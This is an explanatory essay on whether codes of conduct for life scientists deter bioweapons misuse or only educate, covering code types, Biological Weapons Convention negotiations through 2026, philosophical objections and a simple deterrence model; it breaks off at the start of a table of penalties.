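# Codes of conduct for scientists: when they deter misuse and when they only educate

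## What codes of conduct are and why life scientists were asked to write them

A code of conduct is a written statement of how the members of a profession or organisation should behave. Medicine, law and engineering adopted such codes in the nineteenth century, when each was trying to establish itself as a self-governing profession. Scientists mostly did not, but since 2001 governments, academies and scientific societies have urged biologists to adopt codes that would help keep life-science research from being turned into weapons. Similar proposals have followed for publishing and releasing research on artificial intelligence. Some people think these codes teach scientists about a risk and state a shared standard, but stop nobody who means harm. Others think they do deter misuse, as long as somebody attaches penalties to them.

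Brian Rappert's *Codes of conduct and biological weapons* (2007) describes "code of conduct" as an umbrella term for many kinds of text that set expectations about how people in the life sciences should think and behave. The term covers codes of ethics, codes of practice and codes of conduct in the narrow sense.

Most of the research that worries governments is dual-use, meaning that it has a legitimate purpose but someone could also use its results to cause harm. Two experiments from the early 2000s became the standard examples. In one, researchers inserted the gene for interleukin-4, an immune-signalling protein, into the mousepox virus. In the other, researchers synthesised poliovirus. Neither was a weapons project, so a ban on weapons work did not settle whether the scientists should go ahead or what they should publish.

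The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, prohibits the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. By May 2025 it had 189 member states. It forbids agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no protective or other peaceful justification, rather than listing specific germs, so the same culture may be lawful in one laboratory and unlawful in another. The treaty has no formal system of verification, and its obligations fall on states. Biologists probably already know that biological weapons are illegal, and the treaty tells them very little about their own experiments. Advocates hoped that codes of conduct would provide that guidance.

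### Three types of code

*Towards a Life Sciences Code* (Rappert 2004), a briefing paper for the BWC debate, introduced the three-part classification of codes that diplomats later took up.

1. An aspirational code states ideals and prescribes no procedure or penalty. The American Society for Microbiology's code of 1985 told members to "discourage any use of microbiology contrary to the welfare of humankind".
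2. An educational code gives guidance on how to act and tries to raise awareness. Rappert drafted one himself, in which life scientists should "strive to become aware of the 'dual-use' applications of their work".
3. An enforceable code comes with a procedure for finding breaches and a penalty for them. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, suggested in 2004 that a code of practice might require "the keeping of comprehensive and auditable laboratory records".

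An inspector can check whether a laboratory keeps records much more easily than whether a microbiologist has discouraged uses of microbiology contrary to human welfare. Two people who disagree about biodefence research could both claim to be discouraging such uses.

Whether a code is enforceable depends on whether somebody looks for breaches and can penalize offenders, not on how precisely it is worded. The Australian Society for Microbiology "requires" its members not to engage knowingly in research for producing biological warfare agents, yet Rappert lists its code among the aspirational ones. In 2003, a British parliamentary committee wanted learned societies and research councils to enforce a code by refusing membership or denying grants. If a funder started denying grants for breaches, an aspirational code could become enforceable without any change to its wording.

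Rappert thought an enforceable code that repeats existing regulations risks being redundant, and an aspirational one risks being irrelevant. He therefore proposed a "matrix" of codes, with each type used where it fits. An enforceable code would suit the containment of pathogens, where standards already exist. He discussed a proposal from the arms-control specialist Graham Pearson to extend laboratories' existing hazard assessments to cover whether the work is lawful under the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. Judgements about the future uses of a surprising result are much harder to put into a rule, and for those he preferred an educational code that would get people arguing.

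### Three effects a code might have

A code of any type might change what scientists do in at least three ways, and people who claim that codes "work" often don't specify which they mean.

The first is deterrence, in which a person refrains from an act because they expect a penalty. Evidence for it would come from people who already know that the act breaches the code and have some reason to do it anyway, but who hold back more often when detection is more likely or the penalty is heavier. The cleanest comparison would vary only the enforcement of the code and keep its text the same. If conduct did not change, that would be evidence against deterrence.

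A code educates, rather than deters, when a person acts differently because they have learned of a risk or duty they did not know about. The evidence would be researchers who had never considered misuse before reading the code, can explain the problem afterwards, and then act on it without the threat of a penalty, for example by changing an experimental design or seeking advice. A better score on a questionnaire would show only that they had learned something, not that their work had changed.

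Norm articulation means putting a shared standard into words so that people can cite it, teach it and hold others to it. Evidence of it would be people using the text, as when a reviewer quotes the code to object to a project, a lecturer builds a class around it, or a legislature borrows its language. Rappert gives the modest example of the American microbiologists' code, which, however vague, let members who worried about biological weapons tie their concern to an official statement of their society. These members already knew about the danger and faced no threat of punishment, so the code neither educated nor deterred them.

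These effects can occur together, which makes the evidence hard to interpret. If a scientist drops a project shortly after her society adopts a code, she may have learned something, she may fear losing a grant, or she may have had doubts all along and can now justify them to her head of department. A count of abandoned projects would not distinguish these reasons.

Early advocates also expected little deterrence from codes. Of the seven aims that Rappert thought reasonable for life-science codes, most concern awareness, discussion, standards and responsibilities. The only one that comes close to deterrence is that a code might be a "modest impediment" to people joining inappropriate programmes of work.

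### Whom a code might address

Rappert found seven audiences in the early proposals. They included members of the public who wanted to see somebody dealing with the problem, and politicians looking for evidence that scientists were responding, so that they need not. A code can satisfy both of those audiences without changing anything in a laboratory. For the question of misuse, four people matter more:

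- *The unaware researcher* has never thought about harmful uses of her work. A penalty cannot influence her while she does not know that the duty exists, so education has to come first.
- *The researcher weighing a risky project* sees the danger and must decide whether to run the experiment, or how much of it to publish. He could use guidance and somebody to consult, and a penalty might tip a close decision. Rappert doubted that a code would help him much if it simply handed him a contentious question and told him it was his responsibility.
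- *The colleague who notices something* needs a standard to point to, somewhere to report, and protection afterwards. The mathematician Michael Atiyah made the case at a UNESCO ethics meeting in 1999: biological weapons are easy to hide, so scientists must be free to denounce what their colleagues are doing without fear of reprisals. The Australian microbiologists' code commits members to support fellows who get into difficulty for adhering to it.
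- *The person who intends harm* already knows what the work is for. Information about misuse is of no help here and might even be useful to him. A code could affect him directly only through a penalty he takes seriously, or indirectly, if it leads a colleague to report him.

A code may therefore succeed with one of these people and fail completely with another. Evidence that it informed the unaware researcher does not show whether it would deter the person who intends harm, and a code that a determined offender ignored may still have been useful to his colleagues.

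### How codes reached the diplomatic agenda

Calls for codes predate 2001. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson made them repeatedly in the 1990s, and in 1999 the British Medical Association recommended that professional codes declare biological weapons unacceptable. Diplomats took up the idea because a stronger measure had failed. States had spent years negotiating a protocol, a legally binding addition that would have strengthened the BWC, but in 2001 the United States rejected the text and the talks stopped. The attacks of 11 September followed that year, and then someone posted letters containing anthrax in the United States.

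On 1 November 2001 President George W. Bush proposed a set of mostly national measures, including that states consider how to devise "a code of ethical conduct that would have universal recognition". The proposal came from a government that had just rejected a binding instrument, which understandably made some observers suspicious. Rappert remarked that so much enthusiasm for codes, with so little attention to what they would contain, might indicate that some people wanted them in place of other controls. Scientific bodies had their own interest in codes. The American Society for Microbiology argued in 2002 that a self-imposed code was preferable to a mandated regime.

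BWC members review the treaty at conferences roughly every five years. In November 2002 the Fifth Review Conference, which had broken off a year earlier over the protocol, agreed to hold annual meetings and set aside the 2005 meeting for the content, promulgation and adoption of codes for scientists. The United States insisted that these meetings not be negotiations, so delegates could discuss codes but had no way to impose one.

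*After COVID-19* (Whitby, Tang and colleagues, 2020) counts 35 working papers from 15 states for 2005. The United States argued that a government cannot oversee every scientist and experiment, and that codes offered the best chance of improving security at the level of the individual researcher. One of Canada's seven papers noted that people can ignore nearly all codes that lack sanctions "with no perceptible consequences". Australia said that many of its scientists in dual-use fields had not considered misuse, and that a code would leave their attitudes largely unchanged unless they were taught about it. A state could accept both Canada's point about deterrence and Australia's about education.

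When codes came up again in 2008, the Netherlands presented a national code, used Rappert's three types to explain what codes are, and said its own was mainly meant to help raise awareness. Whitby and colleagues read the Geneva discussions as pointing towards an aspirational international code, which each country would turn into more specific codes to suit its own requirements.

China took up that idea in December 2015, when it proposed that BWC members develop a template code of conduct. In 2016, China and Pakistan submitted a paper with nine elements, including legal restraint, research integrity and limits on the spread of research. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Chinese government and the BWC's support unit organised a seminar on the draft in Tianjin in June 2018. That same year, China and Pakistan brought a full model code to a BWC meeting of experts.

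The final text, the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists, was less ambitious in form. Published in 2021, it contains ten principles for people who write or revise codes. Three bodies developed it: a biosafety centre at Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States, and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 academies. Wang reported in *China proposes global code of conduct on biosecurity* that scientists from more than 20 countries took part and that China presented the result in Geneva while it was quarrelling with the United States over the origins of Covid-19. The InterAcademy Partnership then urged BWC members to endorse the guidelines at their 2022 Review Conference. The precedent for this was a 2015 set of ethical guidelines for chemists, which the organisation that implements the treaty against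 chemical weapons had backed.

### What BWC members have agreed by late 2026

BWC members have agreed only to encourage codes of conduct. The 2006 Review Conference recognised the value of codes, and a working paper on the Tianjin Guidelines in the United Nations archive quotes earlier BWC language calling on states to support the "development, promulgation and adoption" of codes. Members have not agreed on a common code, a duty to have national codes, or any penalty for a scientist who breaks one.

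A Working Group that the 2022 conference set up to strengthen the treaty is now trying to go further. It decides by consensus, so a single state can block any wording. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), dated 1 October, would encourage states to promote a culture of responsibility by developing or updating "voluntary codes of conduct", alongside bioethics education and awareness-raising tools. States would also "welcome" the Tianjin Guidelines as "one of the useful models for voluntary use". Of the three effects, the two paragraphs containing these provisions cover education and norm articulation. They contain nothing on finding or punishing breaches.

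Even so, the mention of the Tianjin guidelines was contentious. In 2022, the United States had advocated endorsing them. In December 2025, it would not accept a paragraph that endorsed them without naming any others, according to CBW Events, which publishes Richard Guthrie's daily reports from BWC meetings. The year ended in what SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, called procedural deadlock, with no substantive report adopted.

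By the following August, the draft sentence used the verb "acknowledge". According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), on the opening day the United States proposed deleting the sentence, Russia opposed that, and Iran preferred "take note". China replied that an earlier text had said "endorse" and that it could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". The session closed on 21 August with only a procedural report. Delegates had by then provisionally agreed on most of the wider draft *ad referendum*, meaning that no state is bound by its agreement to any part if the whole fails. The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and any report it adopts then goes to the Review Conference due in 2027.

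## The view that codes do not deter, and the dispute over what else they achieve

Whichever verb the delegates in Geneva finally choose for the Tianjin Guidelines, the codes they have in mind are voluntary. Many people who support voluntary codes do not expect them to stop anybody who means harm. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A person who plans to hurt people with a pathogen already knows that almost everyone condemns it, and he has decided to go ahead. If he meets the same condemnation in a code, he learns nothing that counts against his plan.
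2. A threat might still stop him, but a code with no procedure for finding breaches and no penalty contains no threat. Where biological weapons are already a crime he is risking prison, and the displeasure of a professional society adds very little to that.
3. So if such a code changes what anyone does, it must be someone who did not intend harm, either because she had never thought about misuse or because she had and wanted to act well.

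The argument depends mainly on step 2, which is true by definition of aspirational and educational codes but false of enforced ones. The argument therefore shows at most that codes without penalties do not deter. Step 1 also has a gap, because it assumes the person already intends harm. A student might read a code twenty years before she has any reason to hurt anybody, and the norm she absorbed could make her less likely to form that intention. This would not be deterrence, since it involves no penalty, and it would be very hard to study.

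### Who holds this view, and on what grounds

The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on dual-use research, set up a working group on codes in 2005. The group consulted focus groups of practising scientists, administrators, leaders of professional organisations, ethicists and people who oversee research locally. According to NSABB's *Enhancing Responsible Science* (February 2012), participants generally agreed that a code will not deter those who intend to do wrong, but disagreed about how far codes influence everyone else. Most had experience of codes and thought they had benefited personally, and participants suggested that a code "can make good people better". They expected codes to help mainly people new to research, or those working where the standards are not obvious.

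Focus groups are weak evidence about deterrence. These participants were presumably people of good will, describing themselves and guessing about people quite unlike them, and probably none of them had seen a code fail to stop a terrorist. Their agreement rests on the three-step argument, which is fairly good, rather than on observation. Rappert also reached this conclusion by reasoning, writing in 2004 that aspirational codes would "almost certainly fail to dissuade those determined to breach them".

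The Federation of American Scientists' *Balancing Scientific Freedom with National Security*, a teaching page on biosecurity, makes the stronger claim that "no one believes that codes of conduct will prevent bioterrorism". The same paragraph quotes the proposers of a code of ethics for the life sciences, who thought it could contribute to deterrence alongside other measures. The consensus seems to be only that codes will not prevent bioterrorism, which leaves open whether they can help deter it.

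The person who intends harm may also be an insider. Issues in Science and Technology's *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism* cites government statements that a US-based microbiologist had most likely carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, using a strain from a culture collection. If so, the attacker belonged to the profession that the American Society for Microbiology's code had addressed since 1985, and the code did not stop him. But an insider has colleagues who might report him.

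NSABB set up a second working group in March 2010, which wrote that a code is "optimally used" for educating scientists and raising their awareness. NSABB describes this as one of two basic assumptions that the group agreed on early and used as the basis for the rest of its work. The other was that scientists should ideally write codes voluntarily, from the bottom up. In October 2010 the group held a roundtable with people from professional societies, universities and industry, who agreed that codes should be aspirational and educational rather than enforceable.

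Neither the assumption nor the roundtable's view was based on a comparison of enforced and unenforced codes. The first working group had recommended that almost every code include enforcement procedures to censure unethical behaviour. The roundtable's participants also wanted to ensure that scientists would not see codes as restrictions on academic freedom. That is a reasonable aim, but it suggests that their preference for unenforced codes reflects what scientists will accept at least as much as what works.

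### People who are neither virtuous nor vicious

The three-step argument can lead to the harsher conclusion that nobody needs codes, if bad people ignore them and good people would behave well without them. The philosopher Judith Lichtenberg (1996), in *What Are Codes of Ethics For?*, replies that this makes two implausible assumptions, that a person of good character always finds it easy to tell what is right and that everyone is either virtuous or vicious.

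Lichtenberg thinks most people fall somewhere in between. They would not do anything grossly immoral, but they stray when the temptation is significant, doing the right thing requires a large sacrifice, the harm to others is relatively slight, and they can get away with it easily. Suppose a biologist has a striking and risky result. Publishing it in full could make her career, while holding back the methods could lose her the credit. The possible harm might be enormous, but it depends on what a stranger does years later, so she can easily treat it as slight. She meets most of Lichtenberg's conditions, though she is nothing like a terrorist.

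A code could influence this biologist in several ways. Most obviously, she may fear her peers' disapproval and learn from the code what they are likely to disapprove of. This complicates the claim that unenforced codes only educate, because if she holds back for fear that her colleagues will think less of her, she is responding to a penalty, although a mild and informal one. Lichtenberg assumes for most of her essay that a code carries some sanction, however minimal, but she also argues that codes can be useful without one.

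Her more interesting suggestion is that a code can make people redescribe what they are doing. She gives the example of a professor who regularly makes passes at his students but has never described this behaviour to himself. He has not worked out a justification for it, and he would not exactly deny that it is wrong. The American Medical Association's code used to call "sexual misconduct" unethical without defining it, so each doctor could assume that his own behaviour did not count. By 1994 the Association had specified that sexual contact during the doctor-patient relationship is misconduct, which is much harder for a doctor to overlook.

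Scientists doing dual-use research can similarly avoid thinking about what they are doing. A virologist may sincerely regard her project as vaccine research and never consider that she is making a virus that vaccines cannot stop. NSABB lists seven categories of research of concern, including work that would disrupt the effectiveness of an immunisation, make an agent more transmissible or alter the range of hosts it infects. If her code includes that list, she can read a description of her own work there, which she may find uncomfortable.

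Lichtenberg's third suggestion is that codes solve coordination problems. A firm that gives up a dubious kind of advertising on its own loses business to its rivals, but no firm is at a disadvantage if a code binds the whole profession. Scientists who withhold dangerous details face a similar problem, because a competitor may publish first. Lichtenberg thinks that compliance above some threshold is usually enough, and that disapproval works best where everyone can see a violation. Codes may therefore work better for publication, which is public, than for laboratory experiments that outsiders cannot see.

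Researchers could fairly easily test whether reading a code changes how scientists describe a project's risks. They could ask scientists to assess a borderline project, show only some of them the code beforehand, and compare their descriptions. It would be harder to test whether scientists still act on the new description when doing so means giving up a publication.

### What a code might do for people of good will

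Even if an unenforced code reaches mainly people who mean no harm, its supporters think it is still worth having. The Royal Society's *The roles of codes of conduct in preventing the misuse of scientific research* (2005) attributes part of the benefit to drafting the code, which makes the people it will apply to discuss how others could misuse their work. Wide consultation shows whether the code is workable and makes more people aware of the problem. NSABB agreed, and added that people who have argued over a code's content come to feel that they own it.

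This benefit fades, because a researcher who joins a department five years later receives the document without having taken part in the debate. NSABB therefore said that institutions should keep revising the code, find people to champion it, and set aside money and time for discussing it. The Royal Society saw more value in codes that researchers have to consult before any new work and again at key stages of a project than in codes they read once, when they join an organisation or sign a contract.

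The Society also wanted codes to build on existing health and safety rules where possible. Scientists at British universities already sign contracts agreeing to comply with safety legislation, and a university can dismiss them for a breach. The Society presented extending those rules mainly as an opportunity for education and training. But if employers wrote the extended code into the same contracts, they could also dismiss scientists for breaching it, so this part of the proposal was fairly close to an enforceable code.

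Teachers can use a code once it exists. NSABB drafted duties for each stage of research, from proposing a project to communicating the results, and invited societies to adopt or adapt them. Under the draft, a researcher with a worrying result should consider delaying its release, adding context, or sending it to a more limited audience. A class can apply those options to the synthesis of poliovirus and disagree about what should have been done, which is probably more instructive than being told that scientists should be responsible. NSABB suggested using codes with real cases in student orientation, laboratory meetings and existing courses on research conduct.

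Codes may also help colleagues to object. The 2005 version of the American Society for Microbiology's code, which NSABB reprints as an example, commits members to reporting any misuse of microbiology, either publicly or to the authorities. A junior researcher who is worried about her supervisor's project can cite that commitment instead of setting her own opinion against his. Under NSABB's draft duties, collaborators should respect expressions of concern and make sure those concerns reach the people responsible for oversight.

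But NSABB reviewed the literature on codes and found that they often lacked a process for protecting whistleblowers. Institutions could check whether a code helps people to speak up by recording how often staff raise concerns before and after its adoption, and whether they cite the code when they do. More reports citing the code would show that staff were using it, though not that misuse had fallen.

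#### Could a court enforce a code that its authors did not?

In negligence law, the standard of care is the caution that a court expects from a reasonable person in the defendant's position. NSABB quotes Campbell and Glass, who argued in the *McGill Law Journal* in 2001 that a professional guideline may become the legally accepted standard of care when a court uses it in its analysis. They were writing about medicine, where guidelines can help a judge decide whether a doctor acted reasonably.

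This challenge to the three-step argument is more serious than it first appears, because a code might carry no penalty of its own and a judge might still later hold someone liable for ignoring it. Step 2 would then be false of that code.

But the argument is much weaker for dual-use research than for medicine. A patient who sues a doctor can usually point to an injury and to the person who treated her. The victim of a biological attack would have to show that a scientist's carelessness contributed to it, even though someone else deliberately carried it out. A vague code would not help the judge much, because it is hard to say what a reasonable microbiologist does to "discourage" misuse. And the threat of a lawsuit would mostly influence careless researchers and the universities that employ them, rather than anyone planning an attack. Lawyers could test the claim by searching for judgments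 that rely on a life-science code. Until they find some, the possibility of liability gives universities a reason to take their codes seriously, but it is little evidence that codes deter.

### Codes that need teaching to work

Two decades after the BWC first took up codes, some of their most persistent advocates concede that scientists learn very little from a code alone. Millett, Dando and Shang (2024), in *Biological Security Education Needs Constant and Systematic Promotion*, argue that creating codes cannot produce a culture of responsibility unless somebody also teaches scientists that the codes exist and why they matter. Novossiolova and Martellini (2019), in *Promoting responsible science and CBRN security through codes of conduct and education*, warned against taking the effectiveness of codes for granted and argued that it depends on sustained teaching tailored to the audience.

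The position is somewhat circular. Supporters recommend codes as a way to raise awareness, but *Strengthening Biological Security after COVID-19*, by Novossiolova, Whitby and colleagues, lists low awareness among the obstacles to developing and adopting codes. Still, in papers submitted to BWC meetings in 2008, China, Japan and Pakistan each treated codes and education as mutually reinforcing, and a little of each plausibly makes the other easier. But if scientists who have had both a code and a course turn out to be better informed, the course may be the main reason.

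Millett and colleagues want teaching to begin at the earliest stage of a scientific career and to continue. They report that educators who try to provide it face full curricula, a lack of time and expertise, and colleagues who doubt that it is necessary. Governments have not made it a priority. Between 2017 and 2022, members of the Global Partnership, an international programme against weapons of mass destruction, funded 311 projects on biological security worth over $1.6 billion. More than 80 of these provided training in laboratory safety and security, while 30 included some education about dual-use research or responsibility. Only seven had a stated main focus on students or young professionals, and these cost less than $4 million altogether, under a quarter of one per cent of the total.

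The article calls for sustained and systematic education. It doesn't specifically call for compulsory courses, but its argument points toward them, since optional courses tend to attract people who already care about the subject. The International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM), in which student teams build and test biological systems, already makes working safely and responsibly a condition of taking part. If a university required every biologist to take a biosecurity course, it would penalize people who skipped the course, but someone who intended harm could avoid the penalty by attending every class and passing the exam.

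### Can anyone settle ethical questions in advance?

The philosopher John Ladd rejected the premise, shared by all the arguments so far, that writing down a standard is a sensible way to guide people. Open Textbooks' *Objections to and Mischievous Side Effects of Codes of Ethics* (2015) quotes him as saying that codes "confuse ethics with law-making". In his view, ethics is a matter of deliberating and arguing, whereas law-making is a matter of setting rules and enforcing them. He thought it was a contradiction to impose principles on other people and call the result ethics, because ethics presupposes that people decide for themselves.

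Lichtenberg replies that this puts too much weight on the word "ethics". If the name is the problem, we can speak of a code of conduct and lose nothing significant. A law against murder also infringes autonomy, and nobody counts that as an objection to the law. She thinks that for most purposes we care more about how people behave than about why. This seems clearly right for biosecurity, where a scientist who locks up her pathogens only because she fears the inspector still keeps them secure. Lichtenberg also denies that codes demand blind obedience. They create a presumption that a professional can override after reflection, and the more important the provision, the stronger the case for overriding it openly.

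These replies leave a more practical form of Ladd's objection unanswered. Rappert cites his claim that nobody can decide by fiat, ahead of time, what conduct will be appropriate. Biodefence is a good example. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported on three secret American projects: a plan to make a more potent strain of anthrax to test vaccines, the assembly and testing of an old Soviet germ bomb, and an attempt to find out whether someone could build a bioweapons plant from commercially available materials. Officials called this threat assessment, and critics disputed the label. Rappert points out that a code like the Australian microbiologists' would not have resolved the dispute. Critics could have cited its ban on research for producing biological warfare agents, while defenders could have cited its provisions on keeping up with new developments and protecting the community from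 microbiological hazards.

Researchers report a similar difficulty. NSABB cites interviews by Schuurbiers and colleagues about a general Dutch code for scientific practice. The scientists found its principles almost self-evident but did not see how these were supposed to guide their conduct.

NSABB's answer was to give researchers ways to evaluate and respond to dual-use risks, instead of fixed rules about known agents. Under such a code, biologists would have to consider misuse when designing a project, look for safer designs, and alert a responsible official if a problem emerged. This meets much of Ladd's objection, because the code would require researchers to deliberate without prescribing what they should conclude.

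A remaining worry is that people will comply without thinking. NSABB quotes Komesaroff and Kerridge, who feared that codes can encourage the belief that good practice "simply involves following a formula". A biologist who has filled in the dual-use section of a form may feel she has dealt with dual use. Researchers could test this by giving two groups an unfamiliar case, only one of them with a checklist, and seeing which group notices more problems. No experiment could show whether a rule imposed from outside counts as ethics, but that question matters little here.

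### Codes as public relations, and as a way to delay regulation

Codes are also good publicity. Lichtenberg compares the suspicion they arouse to people's reaction to a "consumer's bill of rights" on a supermarket wall. Dallas Willard's *How to Make 'Professional Ethics' Ethics* describes an association of restaurant owners who wanted to reassure potential customers and possibly to pre-empt control by local governments. Rappert reports the same charge against the professions, that their codes can serve as public relations to stave off other, sometimes more prudent, regulation.

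The suspicion has some basis, since advocates have recommended codes partly because of how they would look to the government. The British parliamentary committee that recommended enforcing codes in 2003 warned that scientists who failed to regulate themselves risked "ill-judged restrictions" from politicians. In a guide for scientific societies that NSABB quotes, the Association of American Medical Colleges recommends codes partly as "convincing evidence of the research community's intent to use federal resources responsibly".

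One reply is that a code can be good publicity and still work. Supporters openly list public trust among the benefits, and reassuring the public is objectionable only if the reassurance is false. Another is that codes have not always replaced law. When the Royal Society recommended them in 2005, British law already required laboratory managers to tell the police if they held certain pathogens, and the Home Secretary could bar named people from access. The Society treated codes as part of a "web of prevention" that also included safety committees, journal editors and funders who reject risky proposals.

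In the best-known example of the charge, the United States rejected the BWC protocol before President Bush proposed a code of ethics, so the code cannot have caused the rejection. A critic would have to argue that discussing codes made it easier for governments to leave the gap unfilled, which may well be true but needs evidence. Minutes or correspondence could provide it by showing that officials had a binding measure ready, postponed or dropped it, and gave a voluntary code as their reason. The order of events alone is not enough, because the same scare tends to produce both codes and demands for legislation.

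### Duties for researchers and not for institutions

In its guidance, NSABB places the basic ethical obligation on "individuals involved in any stage of life sciences research" and calls scientists the most critical tool for oversight. This may give duties to the people with the least power to carry them out, while universities, companies and funders avoid responsibility. NSABB cites the legal scholar Victoria Sutton, who warned against putting a "disproportionate burden on the individual researcher".

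Sutton was criticizing binding rules, however, and NSABB extended her criticism to voluntary codes. Her *Smarter regulations* (2009) is about the regulatory burden of the Select Agent Program, the American system of controls on listed pathogens and toxins, and whether that burden has held back scientific advances. In the passage NSABB quotes, she argues that the United States may fall short of its biosafety and biosecurity goals because regulation targets almost only researchers. The next step she proposes is a treaty, in the form of an international framework convention.

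The extension is fair, because a postdoc can do little to meet a duty to foresee misuse if her university gives her no time to think about it, nobody to consult and no committee to take it to. A penalty would make her position worse by making her liable for a judgement that her institution had not equipped her to make.

The reply is that a code need not address only individuals. NSABB also drafted duties for managers, who should build systems and training to identify risky research, and for those who run proposal review at funding agencies, who should make sure that reviewers can recognise it. Such duties are harder to enforce against an institution, because a professional society can expel a member but has no comparable power over a university. A funder does have such power. Anyone can check part of Sutton's complaint by counting how many duties in a set of codes fall on individuals and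 how many on organisations. Testing whether a different division would prevent more misuse would require comparing institutions over time, and the comparison might show nothing because so few cases of misuse are known.

### Would something else teach better?

Even if codes do teach people, a scientific society that spends two years drafting one might have put the time to better use. Rappert considered this a key issue in judging educational codes. NSABB conceded in its own toolkit for code writers that, depending on how much dual-use research an institution does, the effort may be better spent on other initiatives, such as courses and good mentoring.

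There are plenty of other ways to teach scientists about misuse that do not need a code. Rappert and Dando's seminars for life scientists began in 2005 and reached 13 countries. More than 6,000 people had taken a free online biosecurity course by early 2024, according to Millett and colleagues. The Federation of American Scientists produced case studies with interviews of researchers whose legitimate work others could misuse, and Novossiolova and colleagues made a series of cartoons about the BWC. But attendance figures do not show that these formats work, and Millett and colleagues admit that their lasting effect is hard to assess. The claim that other formats teach better than codes therefore has about as little support as the claim that codes teach well.

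Supporters of codes can probably reply best by conceding that a good seminar may well teach more than a code does, while pointing out that it does not produce an official text. A researcher who objects to her supervisor's experiment is in a stronger position if she can quote something her professional society has adopted, and a judge looking for the standard of care also needs a document. On this view, the main reason to have a code is to state the profession's norms, and courses can do most of the teaching.

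A fair test would assign some departments a seminar, some a code, and some a seminar built around the code, then check a year later which scientists had identified dual-use problems in their own proposals and what they had done about them. NSABB had no such evidence. In its literature review, it repeated Rappert's remark that little is known about how effective codes are in practice, and its working group asked for more data on what makes a code effective.

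## The view that codes deter when penalties are attached

The argument that codes do not deter applies only to codes without penalties, so adding penalties is the obvious remedy. Rappert found that social scientists and ethicists were generally lukewarm or sceptical about codes that nobody enforces, but thought that enforceable codes did not face "the same degree of prima facie doubt". However, a penalty deters only people who care about it and think they might incur it, which excludes some of the people codes are supposed to stop.

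### A simple model of deterrence

Economists and criminologists often treat breaking a rule as a gamble. A person refrains when

p × C > G

Here p is a scientist's chance of being caught and punished, C is what she would lose from the penalty, and G is what she would gain by breaking the rule. All three are her own estimates, so a funder that secretly audits every grant will deter nobody until researchers hear about the audits.

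Suppose a biologist's code requires a dual-use review before she starts an experiment. In this review, a committee considers how other people could misuse her results. It would take eight weeks, and a rival group is close behind her. The numbers in this example are invented and are in weeks of her working time.

Under a code without penalties, she thinks there is a 10% chance that a colleague will notice she skipped the review and complain. A complaint would lead to an awkward conversation with her head of department, which she would give up two weeks of work to avoid. She expects to lose 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 weeks by skipping the review and to gain eight weeks, so she skips it.

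Now her funder announces that it will end the grant of anyone it catches skipping a review. The text of the code stays the same. Losing the grant would set her back 100 weeks, so at the same 10% chance of being caught, her expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10 weeks. That is more than eight weeks, so she goes to the committee.

She could easily change her mind again. Her 10% might combine a 20% chance that the funder finds out with a 50% chance that it then acts. If she hears that the funder hates ending grants and acts in only 25% of cases, the chance of a penalty falls to 5% and the expected loss to five weeks.

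### Why the same sum fails for someone planning an attack

If one of her colleagues were planning to release a pathogen and faced the same 10% chance of losing the same grant, his expected loss would still be ten weeks of work. That would not deter anyone prepared to commit mass murder. A heavier professional penalty would hardly matter to someone who already risks prison.

Someone planning misuse is also harder to catch, because he has no reason to tell a committee his plans. Since 1994 Britain had run a voluntary scheme for vetting students, meant to keep foreign weapons programmes from benefiting from British universities. According to *The Government Reply to the Eighth Report* (2004), counter-terrorism experts considered whether the scheme could also catch terrorists, and concluded that no mechanism could at the time distinguish a potential terrorist from the "background noise" of other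 students.

Attackers may still respond to some threats. Whoever posted the anthrax letters in 2001 did so anonymously, which suggests that he did not want to be identified. Someone like him might be deterred if he knew that investigators could reliably trace a strain to a particular laboratory. The deterrent would be the threat of prosecution, not the code itself, but a code could help by getting laboratories to keep the records that investigators need.

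A regulator could also stop a scientist from misusing a pathogen by refusing him access to it. This would be prevention rather than deterrence, because it would work even if he feared no penalty.

### Certainty of punishment and severity of punishment

In the model, doubling the chance of a penalty has exactly the same effect as doubling the penalty. Real offenders do not seem to behave this way. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, reviews the research on crime and concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters more effectively than the severity of what follows. He relies on five studies of the threat of prison that he finds convincing:

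- In a randomised trial of ways to make people pay court-ordered fines, the threat of imminent imprisonment worked very well, even when the time in prison would be short.
- California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two convictions for certain serious felonies with 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rates were about 20% lower than those of similar people who had been tried for a second such felony but convicted of a lesser one.
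- Richmond, Virginia, sent felons who committed gun crimes to the federal courts, where sentences were much longer. This had no apparent effect on gun homicides.
- Offenders in Florida face much heavier penalties from the age of 18, but offending fell only very slightly at that birthday, and the fall was not statistically significant.
- In a national survey, young men who reached the age of adult criminal responsibility put their chance of going to jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher on average. There was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

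Nagin takes these results to show that lengthening an already long sentence deters little, while a short sentence can deter a great deal if people are sure they would receive it. He thinks certainty is not enough by itself, because the consequence still has to be unpleasant enough to outweigh the temptation.

Tyler (2024) also ranks the likelihood of punishment first, then its speed, then its severity. Nagin is less confident about speed, since a person might rationally prefer to get a punishment over with. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* calls the certainty of being caught "vastly more powerful" than the punishment, but it summarizes an earlier essay by Nagin, so it is not independent support.

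None of these studies was about scientists deciding whether to go to a review committee, and a biologist with a career to protect may well be easier to deter than a man with two felony convictions. Nagin suggests that certainty matters so much partly because people who are arrested lose the respect of friends and family and their social and economic standing, whatever sentence they receive. A scientist whose funder investigates her might similarly lose collaborators and job offers before anyone reaches a verdict.

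The trial with court fines seems the most relevant to codes because the courts knew who owed money and could easily see who had not paid. A funder likewise knows who holds its grants, and it could withhold money until it receives a record of the dual-use review. The chance of detecting a missing review would then be close to 100%, and in the invented example any penalty worth slightly more than eight weeks would be enough. A delayed payment might be sufficient. The weakness is that the funder still would not know whether she had described the experiment honestly in the review.

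### The penalties a code can carry

| Penalty | Who imposes it | How a breach might come to light |
|---|---|---|
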